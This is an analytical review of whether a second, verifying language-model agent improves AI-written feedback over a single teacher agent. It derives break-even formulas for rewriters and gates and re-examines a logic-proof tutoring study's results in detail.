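# Does a second, verifying agent improve AI feedback over a single teacher agent?

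## What a second agent can do to feedback, and when the arithmetic favours it

AI feedback is commentary that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes on a piece of work, such as a student's proof, a short science answer, a program that will not run, or a referee's report on a scientific paper. The learner may be a person, another AI model in training, or a simulated student, which is a model that plays the learner so that researchers can test feedback without a classroom. In the single-agent baseline, one model, the teacher agent, reads the work and sends its comment straight to the learner. The alternative adds a verifier agent, a separate model call that examines the comment before the learner sees it. Researchers also call the verifier a judge, validator or critic.

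Language models make mistakes that read fluently, and a wrong comment can teach a student the wrong rule. A second agent that checks the comments will catch some of these mistakes. But it is also a language model, and it can make mistakes on comments that were already fine. Whether it helps more than it harms depends on a few rates that researchers can measure.

### One exchange

In *When Verification Hurts*, Yasir, Tithi and colleagues (2026) built tutoring pipelines for propositional logic, in which a student works from premises to a conclusion one rule at a time. In one sample exchange, a simulated student has "if S then D" and "not D" and proposes "not S" as the next step. The step is correct, but the student cites the wrong rule, Simplification, which splits "P and Q" into its halves and doesn't apply here because "if S then D" contains no "and". The correct rule is Modus Tollens, which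 derives "not S" from those two statements.

The instructions for the Tutor, the teacher agent in this pipeline, gave "not S" as the target but not the rule that leads there. The Tutor accepted Simplification and opened its comment with "Excellent reasoning!" The Judge, the verifier agent, had the full derivation. It marked the Tutor's comment incorrect and replaced it with a warning that Simplification does not work on a conditional.

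Yasir and colleagues present this as a success, and the Judge did detect the bad comment. But its replacement suggests turning "if S then D" into a form more suitable for Simplification. No rewording of "if S then D" will yield "not S", because the student also needs the premise "not D", which the new comment leaves out. The Judge fixed about half of the fault it found. Detecting a bad comment and writing a good one are different abilities, so any calculation of the Judge's benefit needs a separate rate for each.

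### What a verifier may do, and how it may differ

A verifier can score a comment, act as a gate that passes or withholds it, or act as a rewriter that can replace it with a new one. A score changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Adding a cut-off turns the score into a gate, and raising the cut-off catches more bad comments but also withholds more good ones. The Judge is a rewriter whose prompt offers only the actions "Enhanced" and "Overridden", with no option to leave a good comment unchanged.

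The verifier also has to differ from the teacher agent, or it is just the same model trying again. Sometimes the two differ only in their role prompts, the instructions that define each agent's job. One such prompt, in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), casts the model as a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic", allows it to list demonstrable errors, and forbids it to write a new answer. The agents can also differ in information access, meaning how much of the correct solution each one sees (nothing, the next step, or the full derivation). They can also run on different underlying models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as checkers of one another's solutions and found that checkers from a different model family generally helped more than a model checking itself.

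These differences often occur together. In the logic exchange, the same model played every part, but the Judge had both a new role and more of the solution than the Tutor. If the Judge does better, the extra information may be the main reason, and checking may add little. So Yasir and colleagues also tested a Teacher, a single agent that has the full derivation and comments directly. They report that the Judge helped where the Tutor was often wrong and did harm where the Tutor was already reliable, as simple arithmetic would lead us to expect.

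### The gain from a rewriter

Suppose every comment is either right or wrong, and let p be the upstream reliability, the share of the teacher agent's comments that are right before any check. A rewriter can improve only the wrong comments, which make up 1 − p of the total. It detects a fraction d of these, and the learner receives the rest, the misses, unchanged. The rewriter corrects a fraction r, the repair rate, of the wrong comments it detects. So (1 − p)dr of all comments go from wrong to right.

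Damage happens among the right comments. The verifier objects to a fraction f of them, and each such objection is a false alarm. A false alarm need not be fatal, since the replacement may be right as well, so let h be the chance that it spoils the comment. The loss is then pfh, and

gain = (1 − p)dr − pfh

The gain is zero when upstream reliability equals

p* = dr / (dr + fh)

Below this break-even point the rewriter helps on balance, and above it the rewriter does harm.

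An example with invented numbers shows how the teacher agent's accuracy can determine whether a verifier helps. In this example, the verifier detects 70% of wrong comments (d = 0.7) and repairs 80% of those it detects (r = 0.8). It also raises a false alarm on 15% of right comments (f = 0.15) and spoils 80% of those it flags (h = 0.8). If the teacher agent is right 60% of the time, then out of 100 comments the verifier detects 28 of the 40 wrong ones and repairs about 22. It flags 9 of the 60 right ones and spoils about 7, for a net gain of about 15 percentage points. If the teacher agent is right 90% of the time, the same verifier repairs between 5 and 6 of the 10 wrong comments but spoils nearly 11 of the 90 right ones, for a net loss of about 5 points. The verifier breaks even when the teacher agent is right about 82% of the time.

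A repair rate of 0.8 is generous for a verifier that doesn't have the solution. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined answers that models changed while debating other agents or reviewing their own work. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, the new answer was wrong between 53% and 94% of the time. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to hard mathematics and science questions, about 35% of the changed answers were right. If r is 0.35 instead of 0.8, break-even falls from 0.82 to 0.67, and the gain at p = 0.6 falls from 15 points to less than 3.

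*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends this arithmetic to repeated rounds, writing the chance of a right answer after each round in terms of the chance before it. If the rates stay constant, accuracy settles where gains and losses cancel, which is the break-even point p* again. Only better rates can raise that level; more rounds cannot. In the invented example, a teacher agent that starts at 60% and one that starts at 90% would both end up near 82% after enough passes through the same rewriter.

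### The gain from a gate

A gate writes nothing, so r and h drop out. What reaches the learner is the right comments that escape a false alarm, p(1 − f), plus the wrong ones that the gate misses, (1 − p)(1 − d). Their sum is the coverage, the share of cases in which the learner gets any feedback at all. Precision is the share of delivered feedback that is good:

precision = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

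With the same d and f as before and p = 0.6, the numerator is 0.51 and the denominator is 0.63. Precision rises from 60% to 81%, and coverage falls from 100% to 63%.

A gate multiplies the ratio of right to wrong comments by (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is greater than one whenever d exceeds f. So a gate raises precision as long as it objects to wrong comments more often than to right ones, however good the teacher agent already is. A gate that objected at random would discard feedback without changing precision. A rewriter can lower precision even when d exceeds f. In the invented example, d is more than four times f, and the rewriter still lost 5 points at p = 0.9.

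The table gives the outcomes for 100 pieces of work under the invented rates.

| Arrangement | Teacher agent right 60% of the time | Teacher agent right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 right, 40 wrong | 90 right, 10 wrong |
| Rewriter | 75 right, 25 wrong | 85 right, 15 wrong |
| Gate | 51 right, 12 wrong, 37 with no comment | 76.5 right, 3 wrong, 20.5 with no comment |

Whether the gate helps depends on how harmful a wrong comment is compared with silence. Suppose a right comment is worth 1 to the learner, silence is worth 0 and a wrong comment is worth −w. The gate helps when w is larger than pf / [(1 − p)d]. At p = 0.6 that threshold is about 0.3, so the gate helps even if wrong comments are only mildly harmful. At p = 0.9 it is about 1.9, so a wrong comment has to do nearly twice as much harm as a right one does good before it makes sense to withhold 13 or 14 good comments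 to stop 7 bad ones.

*Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models* (2023) already used precision and coverage to assess AI feedback, plotting one against the other for explanations of broken programs. On one of its two sets of programs, the validation step kept coverage at 64%, while a perfect validator would have reached 75% at the same precision. Because the validator was imperfect, some learners who could have had a good explanation got none.

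Lu and colleagues derive the same precision formula in a different way. Their "verifier gain" is precision minus the accuracy of the unchecked model, and it estimates the benefit of drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. Under that scheme everyone gets an answer, but lower coverage means more computing time. At 63% coverage, it takes about 1.6 attempts on average to produce an answer the verifier accepts. The estimate assumes that the model will eventually produce a right answer, which it may not do on a hard problem.

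### Rates that researchers have measured

Several papers measure separately how often review corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, defined a Confidence Level, the probability that a model keeps a right answer after reviewing it, and a Critique Score, the probability that it corrects a wrong one. Accuracy after the review is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy before it. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the change in accuracy as (1 − p)c − pγ, where c is the correction rate and γ the corruption rate. This is the rewriter formula with c for dr and γ for fh. Reitich credits Yang and colleagues with the closest earlier work and notes that Liu and Meng defined the same two rates independently in 2026. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls the two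 rates RecoveryRate and HarmRate and has the broadest measurements, covering 29 models.

All of these studies concern answers to questions rather than comments on a learner's work, but the same arithmetic applies. The next table takes pairs of rates from three of the papers and gives the break-even point for each pair. The top two rows come from Reitich, who had one model solve arithmetic problems again with another model's worked solution in view. In the middle two rows, from Zhang, and the last two, from Yang and colleagues, a model revised its own answers. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems, and BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

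| Case | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solution | 39.5% | 27.2% | 83.8% | 59% | −16.4 |
| Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solution | 80.4% | 5.8% | 34.6% | 93% | +50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | 35.0% | 5.4% | 89.3% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 35.0% | 19.1% | 17.4% | 65% | +25.5 |
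| GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K | 23.9% | 3.2% | 93.6% | 88% | −1.5 |
| Llama3-8B on GSM8K | 44.9% | 8.3% | 71.0% | 84% | +7.1 |

In the middle pair, both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers, but the smaller one was more than three times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. It still gained 25 points because it had very few right answers to lose, while the larger model's score fell. Anyone judging the two by their net effect would wrongly conclude that the smaller model was the better checker.

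More careful checking can raise the break-even point. *AMTFV* (2026), a method in which a model checks mathematical answers with tools, corrected 18.4% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.8% of right ones, which puts break-even at 87%. Of the two rival methods in the same comparison, one corrected 9.4% and spoiled 3.7%, for a break-even point of 72%, and the other corrected 12.2% and spoiled 4.2%, for a break-even point of 74%.

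Splitting c further into detection (d) and repair (r) is useful for reasoning, but the two rates are easy to mismeasure. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models whether their wrong answers contained an error, and separately asked them to check and correct those answers. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of its errors but corrected 29%. If the correction rate were detection times repair, r would have to be 2.9, which is impossible. Presumably the model reworked some problems and reached the right answer without identifying the error. So d and r have to be measured in the same call, by recording the verifier's verdict and its replacement together.

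The measurements also don't all agree on how often right answers change. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the changes they observed were to right answers, which would make false alarms almost irrelevant. That is hard to reconcile with another result in their paper, where a very small Llama model fell from 42% to 33% accuracy over the course of a debate. Accuracy can only fall if right answers turn wrong or become unreadable. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science questions, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models. When right answers turned wrong, 70% of the time it was because the model found a problem that was not there. The net loss was largest on the easy questions, which had the most right answers to lose.

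### Why the rates move

The rates d, r, f and h depend on which teacher agent wrote the comments, so a p* calculated from one agent's comments is not a reliable threshold above which to switch the verifier off for other agents. A better teacher agent makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain were hard to avoid and are often hard to spot too.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves and make superficial errors, whereas strong ones tend to make a mistake early and then reason from it consistently, so their wrong solutions read like correct ones.

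Setting d to 0.17 in the invented example, with everything else unchanged, lowers break-even from 0.82 to 0.53. The gate does little better, because d is now barely above f. At p = 0.9 it would withhold 15% of all comments to raise precision from 90% to 90.2%. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept right solutions slightly more often when a stronger model wrote them, which should mean fewer false alarms. But even if false alarms fell from 15% to 5%, the rewriter's break-even would rise only to 0.77, still well below the teacher agent's 90%.

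Errors may also be harder to correct in stronger models. In Li's experiment, the strongest model, at 94% accuracy, corrected 17% of its errors, compared with 27% and 29% for the two weaker ones. Li attributes this to strong models being left with "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak models make more calculation mistakes. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The strongest model made only 30 errors and corrected 5 of them, and the models themselves sorted the errors into types.

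Zhou and colleagues noticed that a verifier tends to solve the problem itself and compare answers, so it raises a false alarm when its own answer is wrong and the one it is checking is right. On hard problems, 39% of false alarms contained this kind of mistake. A verifier given the full derivation should be less prone to it, which is one good reason to care about what information the verifier can access.

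The prompt also affects both rates, and one that gets more wrong answers corrected usually gets more right ones spoiled. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to look for errors instead of just asking the question again, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 29% to 49%, averaged over three tests, while the share of right answers it spoiled rose from 9% to 32%. Break-even fell from 76% to 60%, so the stricter critic helped only if the author's initial accuracy was below 60%. Yang and colleagues improved both rates together through further training rather than by rewording the prompt.

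### Four questions for every case

How much a second agent appears to help depends on the baseline. In Zhang's figures for arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.4% when it kept its initial answers, 43.0% when it always revised them, and 43.6% when a learned selector decided which questions to revise. The selector's gain is about 26 points over the initial answers but only 0.6 over always revising. Likewise, a verifier with the full derivation should be compared with a single agent that also has it, not only with a teacher agent that lacks it.

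Giving a model more material can make its revisions worse. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When it also had a helper text from another model, it broke 100.

The effect of a second agent depends on what it is allowed to do. With the same detection rate, it can work well when it only approves or blocks feedback but do harm when it rewrites it. It also matters whether a rewriting agent may leave feedback unchanged or must always produce a new version.

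A before-and-after score doesn't show how many errors a review corrected or how many right answers it spoiled. Reitich re-examined a published result in which GPT-4 dropped from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 after reviewing its own work. The totals fit equally well whether GPT-4 corrected none of its 9 errors and spoiled 8 right answers, or corrected all 9 and spoiled 17. Feedback is harder to score because raters must also decide what counts as right. In its comment on the logic proof, the Judge correctly tells the student that Simplification does not apply. A rater checking whether the comment identifies the student's error would pass it, but one checking whether the student could now find the proper rule probably would not.

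## Logic proofs: a judge that helps weak tutors and costs strong ones

Yasir and colleagues gave the Tutor, the Teacher and the Judge the same 516 unfinished logic proofs and measured how often a simulated student got the next step right after each kind of comment. They concluded that a verifier helps when the Tutor is right less than 70% of the time and does harm when it is right more than 85% of the time. Their figures show a difference between weak and strong models, but the harm they report for strong models is relative to the Teacher, whose comments the Judge did not check. With those models, the student got the next step right about as often after the Judge's comments as after the Tutor's, which the Judge did check.

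### The experiment

The proofs come from the logs of a tutoring program that undergraduates use in a discrete mathematics course. Each proof state is a snapshot of one of 32 problems, with the premises, any statements the student has derived so far, and the target conclusion. The simulated student has to give the single best next step, which of 15 inference rules justifies it, and the earlier statements it follows from.

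To mark the answers, the researchers built a graph for each problem. Each point is a proof state, and an arrow links one state to another that can be reached by applying one rule once. Each arrow is labeled with the rule and the statements it uses. The distance from a state to the conclusion is the number of arrows on the shortest path, and a step is optimal if it shortens that distance by one. The marking therefore doesn't depend on another language model. But the graph can't contain every valid step, because the rule of Addition turns "P" into "P or Q" for any Q, which makes infinitely many statements derivable. Yasir and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics rely on a predefined solution space.

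Each proof state gets one round of feedback. The student weighs two or three candidate steps and picks one, a feedback agent comments in two or three sentences, and the student either revises the step or replies "No Improvement Needed". The researchers included that reply so that students wouldn't change correct answers, but it also leaves the student little reason to recheck a step that the comment wrongly approves.

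The Tutor sees the student's work and only the formula for the correct next step. It has instructions to work out which rule and statements lead to that formula before it comments. The Teacher also gets the rule and the statements. The study calls this complete justification of one step a "full derivation", but it doesn't include the rest of the proof. The Judge has everything the Teacher has, plus the Tutor's comment. It classifies the student's step, assesses the comment, and then enhances or overrides it. The student works from the Judge's version. All three agents have instructions to guide the student with questions rather than reveal the step, the rule or the statements.

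Each of the seven models played every role in its own run. In the GPT-4.1 run, for example, GPT-4.1 was the student, the Tutor that commented on the student's work, and the Judge that checked those comments.

### Accuracy after feedback

The table orders the models by how often their Tutor worked out the right rule. All figures are percentages of proof states, except in the last two columns, which give differences in percentage points.

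| Model | Tutor finds the rule | Student before feedback | After Tutor | After Teacher | After Judge | Judge minus Tutor | Judge minus Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 18.0 | 24.3 | 34.4 | 39.3 | +15.0 | +4.9 |
| Mistral Large | 54.8 | 23.7 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 56.4 | +18.0 | +14.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.3 | 21.3 | 42.8 | 61.2 | 75.4 | +32.6 | +14.1 |
| o3 | 60.1 | 24.8 | 48.3 | 61.2 | 75.6 | +27.3 | +14.3 |
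| Qwen-3-32B | 70.2 | 46.0 | 60.4 | 63.6 | 66.9 | +6.5 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 56.0 | 76.6 | 84.3 | 79.8 | +3.3 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.8 | 52.5 | 73.9 | 78.8 | 73.0 | −1.0 | −5.8 |

Yasir and colleagues measure upstream reliability by how often the Tutor finds the right rule. This is only a proxy, since a Tutor can find the rule and still write a poor comment. Gemini's Tutor found the right rule 86% of the time, but the student who read its comments was right only 74% of the time.

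The reported loss of 4 to 6 points for strong models is in the last column. With the Judge, DeepSeek scored 3 points higher than with the Tutor, and Gemini scored 1 point lower. Gemini gave 139 wrong answers after the Judge and 134 after the Tutor, and this difference of 5 proof states is too small to count as evidence of harm.

The reported gains use two different baselines. Yasir and colleagues report an average gain of 35 points for weak models alongside a loss of about 5 for strong ones, but they measure the gain from the student's accuracy before any feedback and the loss from the Teacher. Measured from before feedback, the strong models also gained, by 20 and 24 points. The four models they name as weak average almost 40 points, and the average falls to about 36 only if Qwen is included. Their conclusion gives a gain of 10 to 14 points over the Teacher, which is comparable with the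 loss because it uses the same baseline. That range is about right for GPT-4.1, o3 and Mistral, but Llama gained only 5 points over its Teacher and Qwen only 3.

The fair baseline for choosing between one agent and two is the Teacher, which has the same derivation as the Judge. Two agents gave better feedback than the Teacher with five of the seven models. Comparing the Judge with the Tutor shows whether checking ruins good comments, and the study found almost no net damage.

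The Teacher's scores also show how much of the Judge's advantage over the Tutor could come from having the derivation alone. GPT-4.1's Judge beat its Tutor by about 33 points, and its Teacher, a single agent with the same derivation, beat the Tutor by 18. The other 14 points would come from everything else that the Judge arrangement changes. With DeepSeek, the derivation raised the Teacher's score by almost 8 points but the Judge's by only 3.

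The worst tutor did not gain the most from a verifier. Llama's Tutor found the right rule only a quarter of the time, so its Judge had the most to correct, yet the gain over the Tutor was less than half of GPT-4.1's. Llama was also the Judge, so in terms of the break-even formula, detection and repair were probably poor as well as upstream reliability.

### Proofs that the Judge lost

The Judge's net gain with GPT-4.1 includes some proof states that got worse. The student was wrong on 200 states after the Teacher's comments and on 127 after the Judge's, a net improvement of 73. Yasir and colleagues report that 89 states went from wrong to right. They don't report how many went from right to wrong, but it must have been 16, the difference between 89 and 73.

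| Model | Wrong after Teacher | Wrong after Judge | Right only with Judge | Right only with Teacher (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 332 | 307 | 55 | 30 |
| Mistral Large | 302 | 226 | 103 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 200 | 127 | 89 | 16 |
| o3 | 200 | 126 | 84 | 10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 200 | 182 | 39 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 104 | 17 | 40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 109 | 139 | 23 | 53 |

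The last column is derived from the published counts and is correct only if they all use the same definition of success. The caption describes the wrong-answer counts as cases where feedback hurt the student, but they match the accuracy scores if they instead count cases where the student was still wrong. For example, GPT-4.1's accuracy is 61.2%, and its 200 wrong answers out of 516 make up the other 38.8%. Qwen's row is less certain because its counts match its scores only if the total was 550 rather than 516.

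Gemini's Judge lost 53 states that its Teacher had won and won 23 that its Teacher had lost. If the two arrangements were equally good, a split this uneven would come up about once in a thousand tries, and DeepSeek's split of 40 to 17 about once in three hundred. These odds are somewhat overstated because the states come from only 32 problems and are not independent, but the Judge probably does do worse than the Teacher.

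The Judges of the strong models, Gemini and DeepSeek, recovered a smaller share of their Teachers' failures and lost a larger share of their successes than GPT-4.1's Judge did. GPT-4.1's Judge succeeded on 45% of the states where its Teacher failed and failed on 5% of those where its Teacher succeeded. Those rates were 21% and 13% for Gemini, and 21% and 9% for DeepSeek. With GPT-4.1's rates, Gemini's Judge would have gained about 28 states over its Teacher instead of losing 30, so having fewer errors to fix doesn't fully explain the loss.

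The low recovery rate makes sense because a strong Teacher's remaining failures are on harder steps. The study scores each step's complexity by how many logical operators the resulting statement contains and how deeply they are nested. The states that GPT-4.1's Teacher got wrong have an average complexity of 4.6, compared with 5.7 for Gemini's and 6.1 for DeepSeek's.

The strong models' Judges seem to have lost mostly ordinary steps, which were much easier than the ones their Teachers got wrong. When Gemini's Judge replaced its Teacher, the number of wrong answers rose from 109 to 139, but their average complexity fell from 5.7 to 4.8. If the 23 states that only the Judge got right were typical of the Teacher's failures, the 53 that only the Teacher got right had an average complexity of about 3.3. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 3.4. Both figures are close to the overall average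 of 3.07, on a scale from 0 to 11, that *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports in a follow-up on the same 516 states.

*Opera* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding, where a critic wrote notes to agents while they worked. Stronger agents solved more tasks they would otherwise have failed, but they also failed more they would otherwise have solved. One explanation in the paper is that stronger models act more readily on feedback, including feedback they don't need. This could also apply to the logic proofs, since a strong Judge always advised an equally strong student. But the proofs match only half of the coding result, because DeepSeek and Gemini had the most losses but also the fewest recoveries.

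### Putting the Judge on top of the Teacher

In a further test, the Judge checked the Teacher's comments instead of the Tutor's. This better isolates the effect of checking, because both agents have the derivation and the Judge adds only a second review. Accuracy rose by 4 points for DeepSeek and stayed level or fell for the other six models.

This result gives little support for Yasir and colleagues' conclusion that the value of verification depends on the upstream error rate and not on information access. GPT-4.1's Teacher left the student wrong on 39% of states and Qwen's Tutor on 40%, yet checking Qwen's Tutor raised accuracy by 6.5 points, while checking GPT-4.1's Teacher didn't help. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but an obvious difference between the two cases is that Qwen's Judge had information its Tutor lacked.

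When GPT-4.1's Judge started from the Tutor's comments, the student reached 75%. The Teacher's comments were better, so the Judge should have done at least as well with those. But if it failed to improve on the Teacher, the student stayed at 61% or lower. The researchers think this is because the Teacher tends to give the answer away and the Judge can't undo that. But the Judge had instructions to override any comment that reveals the solution, so either it didn't follow them or something else went wrong.

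The puzzle may come from the reporting. Yasir and colleagues give no table for this test and don't state the baseline for the new scores. If DeepSeek's 4 points are a gain over its Teacher, the combination reached about 88%, the best score in the study. If they are a gain over its usual Judge, it reached about 84%, the same as the Teacher alone. On the second reading, "neutral or harmful" for GPT-4.1 would mean 75% or lower, which could still be well above the Teacher's 61%. The first reading fits the paper's argument better, but the test is weak evidence until the scores are available.

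### Four ways the comments failed

Accuracy scores don't show why a comment failed, so three experts also rated a sample of the feedback. All three had been teaching assistants for the course and had worked on the tutoring program. For each model, they rated 10 responses from each condition from 1 to 3 on whether the feedback identified the mistake, was correct, revealed the answer and gave the student something to act on. Yasir and colleagues describe four kinds of failure.

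In the first kind, which they call the echo effect, a weak Tutor repeats the student's wrong rule. The Tutor that praised using Simplification on "if S then D" did this. In another exchange, the student correctly proposes S from "if not-Q or P, then S" and "not-Q or P", but cites Disjunctive Syllogism, which needs an "or" statement and the denial of one of its halves. The correct rule is Modus Ponens, which gives the second part of an "if" statement once you have the first. The Tutor accepts Disjunctive Syllogism and praises the reasoning.

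The Judge overrode this comment too, and its replacement was much better than the one in the Simplification exchange. It named the two statements the student was using and asked which rule applies to them, which a student who knows the rules can answer. In the Simplification exchange, the Judge rejected the wrong rule but then gave a hint that leads away from Modus Tollens, the rule the step needs. Both cases would count as successful detections, even though the Simplification hint was a poor repair.

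Weak Tutors echo because they often can't work out the rule. Modus Tollens was the correct rule in 40 of the states. Llama's Tutor identified it in 10% of them, GPT-4.1's in 50% and DeepSeek's in 87%. The Judge doesn't have to work out the rule, because its prompt includes it.

A second look might catch some echoes even without the answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often write proofs with faulty inferences that they reject when shown those inferences on their own. But the Judge in the tutoring study always had the derivation, so we don't know how many echoes it would have caught without it.

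In the closely related category of partial-correctness validation, the student reaches the right step by bad reasoning and the Tutor approves both. Both exchanges above are also examples, so the two categories overlap. This matters for the accuracy scores because a student can end up with the right formula and still misunderstand the rule. The experts' correctness ratings stayed moderate even where accuracy improved, which Yasir and colleagues take as a sign that accuracy overstates how much of the reasoning the feedback repaired.

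The Teacher's typical failure is premature revelation, in which it gives away the step or most of the derivation and the student copies the answer without following the reasoning. The published example uses the same premises as the Simplification exchange. The student proposes "not I". The best step, according to the information given to the Teacher, is "not S", which follows by Modus Tollens from "if S then D" and "not D". The Teacher suggests using "MP on (S > D) and ¬D to get ¬D", where MP is Modus Ponens.

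This does reveal which statements to use, but it is also wrong. Modus Ponens doesn't apply to those two statements, and "not D" is a premise, so it doesn't need to be derived. The Teacher made this mistake even though its prompt included the correct rule. We can't tell from one example how common such mistakes are, but some of the Teacher's failures are evidently errors and not just cases of saying too much.

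Yasir and colleagues attribute the strong models' losses to over-specification. When the Judge overrode a comment that was already good, the experts found the new version harder to act on. The term is a little confusing, because the researchers describe these comments both as narrowing the student's reasoning and as "overly abstract". They seem to mean that the Judge pushes the student towards one particular derivation without making clear what to do next.

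This may have happened partly because the Judge had to rewrite even good comments. Letting it leave comments unchanged would show how much of the loss comes from the prompt and how much from the Judge's mistakes. This change is also simpler than the system Yasir and colleagues propose, which would estimate the Tutor's reliability and the problem's difficulty before deciding whether to call the Judge.

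The human ratings are too few to settle the matter. The experts read only 20 Judge responses for the two strong models combined, and some of those will have replaced bad comments. The researchers also kept adding examples until the raters' agreement passed a set threshold, which tends to make agreement look better than it is. The ratings show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often each one occurs or how many of the lost proofs it accounts for.

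### The complexity ceiling

Yasir and colleagues also report that no model and no arrangement of agents reliably succeeds on steps with a complexity above 4 to 5. They calculate the complexity of a step from the statement it produces:

complexity = sum over all operators of w × α^depth

Here w is a weight for the type of operator ("not", "and", "or", "if", "if and only if"), depth is how deeply the operator is nested, and α is a number greater than 1 that makes nested operators count for more. A single letter has no operators, so it scores 0. According to the study, steps below 2.5 need little help, steps between 2.5 and 4 gain the most from a Judge, and steps above 4.5 remain difficult regardless of feedback.

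A ceiling at 4 to 5 would affect a fair amount of ordinary coursework, since the average step scores about 3 with a standard deviation of 2.5. But the main evidence for the ceiling is the average complexity of the states that stayed wrong, which ranges from 3.4 for Llama's Tutor to 6.1 for DeepSeek's Teacher. This average covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often the student succeeded at each level. DeepSeek's student could have solved most steps at level 5 and still had failures averaging 6.1.

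The study's statistical model doesn't clearly support a ceiling either. Without feedback, each additional point of complexity cuts Gemini's odds of a correct answer by about 42%. The coefficient for the Judge more than cancels this, so complexity should not lower the odds when there is a Judge. But Gemini's failures after the Judge were well above average in complexity, which is hard to reconcile with the model.

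Complexity also leaves out part of what makes a step hard, because it depends only on the result, not on how to derive it. Constructive Dilemma takes "if P then Q", "if R then S" and "P or R" and derives "Q or S". The result can have just one operator, but the student has to combine three statements to reach it. Constructive Dilemma was the correct rule in 27 states. GPT-4.1's Tutor identified it in 7% of them and Mistral's in 3%.

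Any ceiling is also specific to the models tested. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested models on writing propositional proofs. GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model than the Gemini in the tutoring study, scored 94%. Their task differs from the tutoring study's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they show how much limits on symbolic reasoning can differ between models.

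### How far the reliability threshold can be trusted

The thresholds of 70% and 85% come from the reliability of Qwen's Tutor (70.2%) and DeepSeek's (84.9%). There is no model in between, so they don't show exactly where the Judge stops being useful. Relative to the Teacher, the Judge's effect changes from positive to negative somewhere in that gap. A straight line between the two models would cross zero at about 76%, but there's no reason to expect the relationship to be linear. Relative to the Tutor, the effect is still positive for DeepSeek, so if it ever turns negative, it would do so at about 85% or higher.

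In this study, the Judge and the student change along with the Tutor, and any of the three could affect how much the Judge helps. GPT-4.1's student began with 21% of steps right, and DeepSeek's with 56%. Isolating the effect of the Tutor's reliability would require testing comments from several Tutors with the same student and Judge.

Some of the gain over weak Tutors might come from giving the student a second attempt. A Tutor that approves a wrong step gives the student no reason to revise it, while almost any objection would make the student try again. Adding a condition in which the student is told only "check your rule" would show how much the content of the Judge's comments matters.

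The student is also a language model, prompted to act like a student. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones in mathematics tutoring. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error about 2% of the time. It matched the real student's type of response, such as giving an answer or asking a question, about half the time. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that simulated students can make tutoring look more effective than it would be with real ones. The Judge's hints might help a person more or less than they helped the model, and a single revised step doesn't show whether either has learned the rule.

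Finally, the Judge arrangement uses two model calls per comment, while the Teacher uses one. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that studies reporting a benefit from several agents seldom give a single agent the same amount of computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) did, and the advantage mostly disappeared. It tested questions that require combining several facts, with a fixed number of tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% and a debate between agents 38.0%. The single agent was clearly behind only at 100 tokens, which left hardly any room to reason.

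Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. An agent bases its message on what it has seen, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than that material did. In the logic study, the Teacher could see everything the Tutor saw and more, so in principle the Tutor's comment gave the Judge no information that the Teacher couldn't have worked out. But this limit applies to an ideal reader. A real model may use its information badly, and having a draft to criticise may help it.

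The logic study has no condition in which the Teacher gets a second call to improve its own comment. In the closest condition, the Judge checks the Teacher. If that test did use the Teacher alone as its baseline, a second call with the same information did not help GPT-4.1, so extra computing probably doesn't explain its 14-point gain.

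## The same proofs again: a judge that inherits the first agent's mistakes

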